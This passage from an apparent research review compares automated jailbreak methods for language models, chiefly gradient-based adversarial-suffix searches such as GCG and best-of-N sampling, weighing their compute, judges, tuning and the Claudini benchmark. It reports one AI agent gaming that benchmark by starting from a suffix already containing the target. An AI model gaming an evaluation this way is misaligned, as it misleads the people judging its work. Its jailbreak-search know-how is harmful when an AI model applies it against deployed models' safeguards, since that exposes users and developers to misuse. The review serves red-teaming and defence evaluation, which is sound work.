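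The reported time savings are puzzling too. BOSS cut GCG's search time from 471 minutes to 195, although both use 500 steps. At the pace of the long run, 195 minutes allows only about 207 steps. Xiao and colleagues attribute the saving to the staged search, but dividing steps among runs doesn't make each step faster. Running several searches at once on the same hardware could save time, but the paper doesn't report doing this. Until someone explains the difference, the saving is weak evidence that several short searches are better than one long one.

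The appendix repeats the comparison with suffixes optimised on Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, another open model. With GCG, ASR on that model rises from 70.5% to 81.0%, and average transfer rises from 43.1% to 63.4%. But according to the table's caption, all standard deviations "are placeholders and should be filled manually", so these results have no usable measure of uncertainty.

### Sampling without a search

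An attacker can favor breadth even more by drawing many candidates independently, testing each one and keeping any that works, without refining any of them. *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach, called best-of-*N* sampling, in a method named LIAR. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with no safety training, continues the request by up to 30 tokens, and the program sends the extended request to the target.

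The paper gives a bound on how far this falls short of an ideal attacker:

$$\tilde\Delta \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*,\,\rho_0)}{N-1}$$

Here *ρ*₀ is GPT-2's probability distribution over suffixes, *ρ*\* is the best possible attacker's distribution, and KL measures how much they differ. The bound shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, and Beetham and colleagues conclude from this that LIAR provably approaches an optimal jailbreak.

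The proof supports a weaker claim, because it measures the gap by the logarithm of a suffix's percentile among GPT-2's suffixes. The best of 100 random draws will usually rank in the top few per cent, whatever the target is. But if only one in a million of GPT-2's suffixes works, nearly all of those in the top few per cent fail. The bound therefore guarantees a suffix that ranks high among GPT-2's, but does not directly bound the ASR.

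The experiments used 104 AdvBench requests and six open models. On average, LIAR succeeded on 32.7% of requests with one attempt, 60.0% with ten and 79.5% with 100, compared with 86.4% for a single suffix optimised by GCG. (The figure for one attempt is slightly too low. It includes 0.94% for Vicuna-13B, where another table in the paper has 10.94%, and the lower rate is impossible because ten attempts could then succeed at most 9.4% of the time, not 31%.)

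LIAR uses GPT-2 to write a suffix in 0.078 seconds, while GCG takes 15 minutes to optimise one. Beetham and colleagues calculate that LIAR can generate over 10,000 attempts before GCG finishes its first. That figure excludes the target model's response time, about 0.19 seconds on Vicuna-7B. Including it reduces the figure to roughly 3,300, still far more than the 100 attempts in the comparison.

The average does not show a failure on the hardest model. The table compares LIAR's results with the restart formula's predictions, which are based on LIAR's one-attempt success rate and assume that all requests are equally difficult.

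| Attempts | Vicuna-7B, measured | Vicuna-7B, predicted | Llama 2 7B, measured | Llama 2 7B, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6% | 12.6% | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| 10 | 53.1% | 74% | 2.3% | 6% |
| 100 | 97.1% | almost 100% | 3.9% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 100% | almost 100% | 9.3% | almost 100% |

On Llama 2, the few early successes come from a handful of easy requests, and further random draws add little. GCG succeeded on 23.7% of requests there, so random draws are a poor substitute for optimisation on a model like this one.

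LIAR's success rates are also inflated. The judge checks only the first 32 tokens of the answer for keywords, and a random continuation can turn the request into a different, harmless one. When the team let Vicuna-7B generate 150 tokens, the ASR with 100 attempts fell from 96.2% to 87.5%.

Independent sampling still involves a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, which the generator's sampling temperature controls. On Vicuna-7B, the lowest temperature tested, 0.1, gave the highest ASR for a single attempt, 18.6%, but reached only 84.6% with 100 attempts because the suffixes were too similar. A temperature of 0.6 gave 15.6% with one attempt and 99.0% with 100. Replacing GPT-2 with the chat version of Llama 2 as the generator made the lack of variety much worse. Llama 2's suffixes succeeded on 32.9% of requests at the first attempt, but on only 41.4% after 100.

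Some methods that seem to search may owe most of their success to sampling. Beetham and colleagues tested PAIR, in which an attacker model refines its prompts over several rounds. The success rate was 98.8% with 30 starts of three rounds each, and 92.7% with 90 starts and no refinement.

### Dividing compute between steps and answers

A researcher can also spend part of the budget optimising a suffix and the rest sampling many answers to it. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, calculated that one GCG step uses as much computation as sampling about 92 answers of 256 tokens. They compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of computation between the two, and found that sampling more answers raised the ASR by up to 37 points over the usual practice of generating a single answer at the end.

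Their results on Llama 3.1 8B show how much each part contributes. The table counts each GCG step as 92 sampled answers. Besides the usual target loss, the team tried an entropy objective, which makes the model's first token as unpredictable as possible so that repeated samples differ more.

| GCG steps | Objective | Answers sampled | Total cost in answers | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50 | 50 | 46% |
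| 0 | none | 1,000 | 1,000 | 65% |
| 5 | target loss | 50 | 510 | 46% |
| 5 | entropy | 50 | 510 | 64% |
| 250 | target loss | 50 | 23,050 | 79% |
| 250 | entropy | 50 | 23,050 | 84% |

Five steps on the target loss did no better than sampling alone and used ten times as much computation. Five steps on the entropy objective did about as well as 1,000 plain samples with half the computation. The long searches reached the highest rates, but they used 23 times as much computation as the largest sampling run in the table, so we can't tell from these figures whether plain sampling would have matched them with the same amount.

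The timing of the sampling made little difference. Beyer and colleagues tried sampling answers only from the final prompt, from a block of late prompts, and from prompts throughout the run, and all three did much better than a single answer. They also tested whether later prompts were better than the first. Only GCG's prompts, and to a lesser extent PAIR's, improved consistently, so for the other methods they compared, sampling more answers would have been a better use of the budget than most of the later optimisation steps.

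## Which selection rule finds the most failures at equal cost?

No published study seems to change only the selection rule in a suffix optimiser. Work on suffixes nearly always changes several parts of the search at once. GPTFuzzer and RedTWIZ do compare selection rules with everything else held fixed, but for choosing prompt templates and attack types rather than suffixes.

The closest comparison by success rate is between GCG and T-GCG, in which Tan and colleagues changed both the shortlist and the choice of incumbent. They ran each search ten times, so we can roughly check whether the differences are due to chance. If their standard deviations describe the spread between runs, T-GCG's five-point lead over GCG on the keyword test is 2.2 standard errors, and its two-point deficit with GPT-4o as the judge is 1.1. The more random setting's eight-point deficit with the same judge is 5.2 standard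 errors. Only this last difference is clearly more than chance, so the experiment is stronger evidence that too much randomness lowers the success rate than that a little raises it.

Two other papers come close to comparing selection rules, but Xiao changes the score rather than the selection rule, and Xu and colleagues change only how the search proposes edits.

### An experiment that would settle it

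A clean test would keep GCG's shortlist and batch size and vary only how the program picks the next suffix to edit. It would compare greedy, softmax and UCB selection, with a random choice among the ten best candidates as a control. If the control did as well as softmax or UCB, any source of variety would work equally well.

Because batches differ, the researcher should set the softmax temperature by its effect, for example so that the best candidate is selected 90%, 50% or 10% of the time.

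UCB needs a different reward from the one in QROA, because a white-box loss has no noise. The reward could be the drop in loss from testing a batch of edits to a suffix, since that drop varies from batch to batch. Suppose four batches of edits have failed to improve a suffix with a loss of 2.5, and no edits have been tested on a suffix with a loss of 2.8. A greedy search with a record of past suffixes would keep editing the first, while UCB would probably edit the second.

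Every rule should get the same amount of computation, starting suffixes and number of tuning trials, and the tuning should use different targets from the final test. The researcher should also record the best suffix found at several budgets, since a rule that explores may find worse suffixes early in the search but better ones later.

A test comparing the rules would have to be large. In one benchmark, GCG's loss on Llama 2 had a standard deviation of 1.3. With that much variation, detecting a difference in loss of 0.3 with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 290 targets per rule, or fewer if all the rules share targets and starting points. For success rates near 50%, detecting a difference of five percentage points would take about 1,570 requests per rule, but the commonly used HarmBench test set has 200. Most of the testing could use random tokens as targets.

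### Thirty-three methods with the same computation

That benchmark comes from *Claudini* and is the closest thing to an equal-compute comparison. *Claudini* ran 33 published methods on five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using its random-token task (a 15-token suffix and a ten-token target) and a budget of 10¹⁷ floating-point operations.

The team estimates that reading one token takes two operations per parameter and computing a gradient takes another four. On a model with 7 billion parameters, evaluating one suffix and its target therefore takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations. The budget covers about 286,000 evaluations, or roughly 550 steps of GCG with its usual batch of 512.

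The table shows the average loss on new targets for five methods that differ in how they choose which candidates to continue. BEAST, the only one not described so far, is a beam search that extends several partial suffixes in parallel.

| Method | What it continues from | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | the best candidate in the batch | 4.43 |
| T-GCG | a softmax draw from the batch | 9.95 |
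| Genetic algorithm of Lapid and colleagues | elites and tournament winners | 10.51 |
| Random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues | one suffix, replaced only by a better one | 12.33 |
| BEAST | several partial suffixes | 13.58 |

The losses must be averages per target token. If they were sums over ten tokens, a model that guessed at random from 32,000 tokens would score above 100, and no method scored above 25. A loss of 4.43 means the model gives a typical target token a probability of about 1%.

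Greedy selection has by far the lowest loss in this table, but the methods differ in much more than their selection rules. The genetic algorithm and the random search don't use gradients. The benchmark also removed the hand-written template and the prepared starting suffixes that the random search originally relied on. None of the 33 methods uses UCB.

T-GCG may have done poorly because of its temperature rather than softmax selection itself. Tan and colleagues set the temperature to between 0.005 and 0.01 times the loss. Random targets can have losses of 10 or more. If the benchmark kept the original settings, a loss of 10 would give a temperature of 0.05 to 0.1, ten times as high as at a loss of 1. With hundreds of similar candidates in a batch, the choice would be close to random.

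At least ten later variants of GCG also did worse than the original. One is Faster-GCG, which had an average loss above 10, although its developers had found that it beat GCG on all five models they tried. *Claudini* cautions that a low rank doesn't prove a method is weak, because the benchmark removes parts designed for harmful requests, such as penalties for refusals. Faster-GCG had no such parts, so this can't explain its result. Its earlier advantage over GCG may depend on small batches, the kind of target or details of the code.

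### How much tuning alone can change

The methods above ran with their default settings. The team then tuned 25 of them on Qwen2.5-7B, running 100 trials of each with Optuna, a program that proposes new settings based on earlier results. For the strongest older method, a GCG variant called I-GCG-LSGM that rescales the gradient inside the model, tuning cut the loss on new targets from 4.02 to 2.45, which means the typical probability of a target token rose from about 2% to 9%.

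Search algorithms written by AI agents did much better. In each round, an agent read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, ran it and studied the outcome. The best algorithms by Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 reached losses of 0.26 and 0.24 on new targets, which correspond to a probability of about 78% per target token. Agent-written algorithms also beat the older methods in attacks on a safety filter, so their advantage isn't limited to random target tokens.

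The next table gives average losses over all five models. MAC smooths the gradient over successive steps, TAO is the search method of Xu and colleagues without its special loss, and ADC adjusts mixtures of tokens by gradient descent.

| Method | Default settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| TAO | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| I-GCG-LSGM | 3.23 | 2.97 |
| ADC | 4.47 | 6.03 |

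Tuning lowered GCG's loss by 1.17, almost the whole gap between GCG and the best of the other 32 methods. Once tuned, plain GCG matches TAO run with its default settings. A paper that compares its own tuned method with GCG at default settings can therefore report a large gain that comes entirely from tuning.

Tuning can also fit one model at the expense of others. After tuning, ADC's loss on Qwen fell from 8.62 to 5.24, but its loss on Llama 2 rose from 6.63 to 10.89. The agents had an advantage here because their run switched from Qwen to Llama 2 and then to Gemma, whereas Optuna worked only on Qwen.

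No method was best on every model. The best agent-written methods averaged 1.85 across the five models, where lower is better. On Llama 2, however, tuned GCG scored 3.05, while the best agent-written method in the same table scored 3.97. A researcher who tested only Llama 2, as many have, would have ranked GCG above all the agent-written methods.

An agent running on GPT-5.5 also found a loophole in the benchmark. The suffix is longer than the target, so the search can start from a suffix that already contains the target. This reduced the loss on new targets to 0.04, lower than any real improvement to the search achieved. The team left the result out of its main comparison. On a prompt-injection task, the same method did worse than the tuned older methods.

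### Did exploration help the agents' methods?

Most of the agents' progress came from combining published methods and tuning them. According to *Claudini*, the few new ideas were mainly ways to escape local minima, which is a form of exploration. The table compares several versions by their best training loss on random targets. "Tuning variants" changed only the settings.

| Version | Tuning variants | Best training loss |
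|---|---|---|
| ADC with rescaled gradients | 7 | 0.539 |
| Record holder, a refinement of that version | 46 | 0.116 |
| ADC, with random changes to runs that stall | 21 | 0.369 |
| The same, but returning to the best state first | 5 | 0.899 |
| ADC, with the best run copied over the worst | 0 | 1.573 |
| Another method, with bandit-style rewards for parallel runs | 2 | 3.606 |

The exploratory versions had worse figures than the record holder, but each figure is the best result among all the variants of that version, so versions with more attempts had a better chance of a low number. The version that copies the best run had only one attempt. If every attempt were equally good on average and differed only by normally distributed luck, the best of 47 would still beat a single attempt by about 2.2 standard deviations.

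The best-scoring version's training loss also had a standard deviation of 0.2, so its lead of 0.25 over the version with random changes may not be reliable. Returning to the best state before making random changes is a more cautious way to explore. It scored worse, but it also had fewer variants.

An earlier GCG-based method with several restarts reached 5.241. Its successor improved this to 4.150 with a single run, but it also dropped other parts of the method, so the restarts may not have caused the worse result.

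The most successful versions adjust several soft suffixes in parallel, round them to real tokens at each step and record the best result, rather than choosing an incumbent from a batch. The balance between exploration and exploitation then depends mainly on the number of parallel runs. ADC uses 16 by default. Two agents working separately arrived at the same algorithm and cut this number, one to 6 and the other to 8, which leaves more steps for each run. They also changed other settings, so this only hints that 16 runs were too many for the budget.

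### Equal steps are not equal cost

Most papers state their budgets in steps or queries, but searches with the same stated budget can require very different amounts of computation. The last column below gives the number of candidates tested multiplied by the number of requests on which the search scores each one.

| Search | Stated budget | Candidates tested | Requests per candidate | Model evaluations |
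|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, original | 500 steps | 256,000 | 1 | 256,000 |
| Faster-GCG | 500 steps | 32,000 | 1 | 32,000 |
| T-GCG | 200 steps | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
| BOSS and TACS | 500 steps | 64,000 | 20 | 1,280,000 |
| QROA | 25,000 queries | about 25,000 | 1 | about 25,000 |

A budget of 500 steps can mean 32,000 evaluations or 40 times as many. Evaluations also differ in how much computation they need. QROA needs the model to generate an answer, whereas a white-box search only needs the probabilities of a fixed target. Counting floating-point operations accounts for much of this variation, but not for how efficiently a method uses the hardware.

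### Judges and chance can change the winner

A lenient judge can raise some scores more than others, so a researcher can't correct a keyword-based score by subtracting a fixed amount. The keyword test and GPT-4o gave different results on whether T-GCG beat GCG, and the gap between their scores also depended on the requests. When Tan and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.2 1B, the gap was 29 points on AdvBench but only 17 on a set of harmful coding requests.

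Randomness in the model's answers has a similar effect. A suffix that works 30% of the time has a 30% chance of counting as a success if the researcher samples one answer, but an 83% chance if the researcher samples five and needs only one to succeed. A search scored with more samples per suffix will therefore look better even if its suffixes are the same. The random-target benchmark avoids this by comparing losses instead of sampled answers.

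These differences are a particular problem when a paper takes its baseline from another paper's results instead of rerunning the older method. For example, a success rate based on a single answer would not be a fair baseline for QROA's ASR@20%.

The name I-GCG can mislead because it refers to two different methods. In *Claudini*, it means a method that changes how the search computes gradients. Xiao and colleagues use it for the method that *Claudini* calls MC-GCG. In the BOSS experiments, MC-GCG did worse than plain GCG on Llama 2, although its developers had presented it as an improvement.

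### Why GCG scores 43.7% in one paper and 30.8% in another

The papers on BOSS and TACS appeared within about a month of each other and share a first author. Both use the same judge and the same numbers of requests, steps and candidates, but GCG succeeds on 43.7% of requests to Llama 2 in the BOSS paper and on 30.8% in the TACS paper.

One visible difference is the prompt. In the BOSS experiments, the text around the request includes instructions on how the model should begin its answer. The optimised tokens also come before the request, although the paper calls them a suffix. The TACS paper doesn't describe its prompt, suffix length or number of runs, but it does state that the loss covers only two target tokens and that the experiments follow the GJO protocol.

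Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced GJO in *Guiding not Forcing*, where they also tested the effect of such an instruction. They argue that GCG wastes effort forcing a model into an opening it wouldn't naturally use, and that the prompt can include a request for that opening instead. The table shows their results for GCG with and without the instruction, alongside results from the other two papers. All the searches used Llama 2, so the rows for other models measure transfer.

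| Model tested | TACS paper | Yang and colleagues, no instruction | Yang and colleagues, instruction | BOSS paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 30.8% | 50.8% | 81.7% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 28.3% | 25.3% | 81.7% | 72.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.7% | 18.7% | 81.2% | 73.8% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 36.3% | 32.3% | 69.0% | 49.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 1.0% | 1.0% | 15.5% | 5.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.3% | 57.3% | 78.2% | 43.3% |

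On Qwen and Vicuna, the TACS figures are close to those without the instruction, and the BOSS figures are much closer to those with it. The instruction is therefore the most likely explanation for most of the gap in transfer, though GPT-3.5 doesn't fit the pattern. It can't fully explain the difference on Llama 2 itself, where the BOSS figure is far below 81.7%. Yang and colleagues optimised 100 tokens and BOSS only 20, which may explain some of that difference.

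The short target could also have lowered GCG's score in the TACS paper. When Yang and colleagues scored only the opening tokens of the target and left out the instruction, the success rate on Llama 2 fell from 50.8% to 20.7%.

The 12.9-point gap between the two papers could also be due to luck. Across three runs without the instruction, the success rate on Llama 2 had a standard deviation of 14.7 points, which is larger than the gap. With the instruction, the standard deviation was only 1.2 points, the same as for GCG in the BOSS paper. The TACS paper doesn't report any spread, so its 30.8% could come from one unlucky run.

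The TACS results have a more serious problem. Xiao reports nine figures for TACS with suffixes optimised on Llama 2: one for Llama 2 itself, seven for other models and an average. All nine are identical to the figures Yang and colleagues had published for GJO, from 77.8% on Llama 2 to 16.7% on GPT-4. In Xiao's own table, GJO scores lower, at 64.0% on Llama 2. Three of the eight success rates for GCG also match the earlier paper exactly.

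The TACS paper doesn't explain the match, and two different searches are very unlikely to give the same results to a decimal place on eight models. One possible cause is a mistake in preparing the table. Until someone explains it, neither the Llama 2 results nor the 10.3-point gain from look-ahead on that model should count as evidence for TACS. The success rates on Llama 3 don't have this problem, but they still come from only one preprint.

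### What small, older models can tell us about current ones

Most of these experiments use open models from 2023 to 2025 with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The best-known chatbots of 2026 are far more capable, and their developers don't release the weights, so only those developers can run a white-box search on them. Everyone else has to rely on transfer or on black-box search, where a different rule may be best.

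Results on newer models are mixed. Tan and colleagues ran GCG on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. GCG succeeded on 4.0% of AdvBench requests and 12.3% of coding requests, as judged by GPT-4o. The keyword test, which looks for stock refusal phrases, was useless because the model's reasoning rarely contains them.

Tan and colleagues suggest that larger models are harder to attack, since the attack success rate on AdvBench was 62.6% for a model with half a billion parameters and 39.9% for one with a billion. But the three models come from different developers, who trained them differently. Size alone is also a poor guide, because plain GCG's success rate varied greatly between the five models of similar size that Eddoubi and colleagues tested. In addition, the runs on GPT-OSS-20B used less than a tenth of the evaluations in a standard GCG run.

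Newer models aren't always more resistant. In the Faster-GCG paper, both GCG and Faster-GCG scored higher on Qwen3.5-4B, a recent small model, than on Llama 2. Xiao and colleagues optimised suffixes on Llama 2 and tested them on a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, where GCG's suffixes succeeded on 44.8% of requests and BOSS's on 56.7%. Xiao and colleagues don't report how often Gemini answered the same prompts without the optimised tokens, so it is unclear how much the search contributed.

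None of these results shows which selection rule would work best on a leading model of 2026. Rankings change even between small models. With default settings, ADC has a lower loss than GCG on Gemma 2 2B (0.27 against 1.78) but a higher one on Llama 2 (6.63 against 4.15). The general problems, such as losses that don't match success and scores that depend on luck, are more likely to carry over to leading models.

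### A weak search makes a defence look strong

A test of a defence can fail to find a working suffix because there is none or because the search missed it. Suppose defence A leaves working suffixes for 80% of requests but makes them hard to find, while defence B leaves them for only 30% but they are easy to find. A weak search might succeed on 8% of requests against A and 25% against B, so A looks safer. A search that finds nearly every working suffix would succeed on almost 80% against A and 30% against B. Someone relying on the weak search would therefore underestimate the danger and choose the defence that leaves more requests vulnerable.

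This can happen without any intention to mislead. A developer may test a defence against the attacks that exist when they design it, and an attacker can later adapt a search to that defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reports that stronger attacks adapted to the defence get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Researchers had already found that testing image classifiers with fixed sets of attacks regularly made defences look more effective than they were.

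*Claudini* proposes that any new defence should at least withstand searches that AI agents have written and tuned, and that papers on new attacks should tune their baselines as carefully as their own methods. Many research groups could do this. The project's most expensive agent subscription cost $200, and each run used five data-centre GPUs, although the final tests on the largest models needed more powerful hardware.
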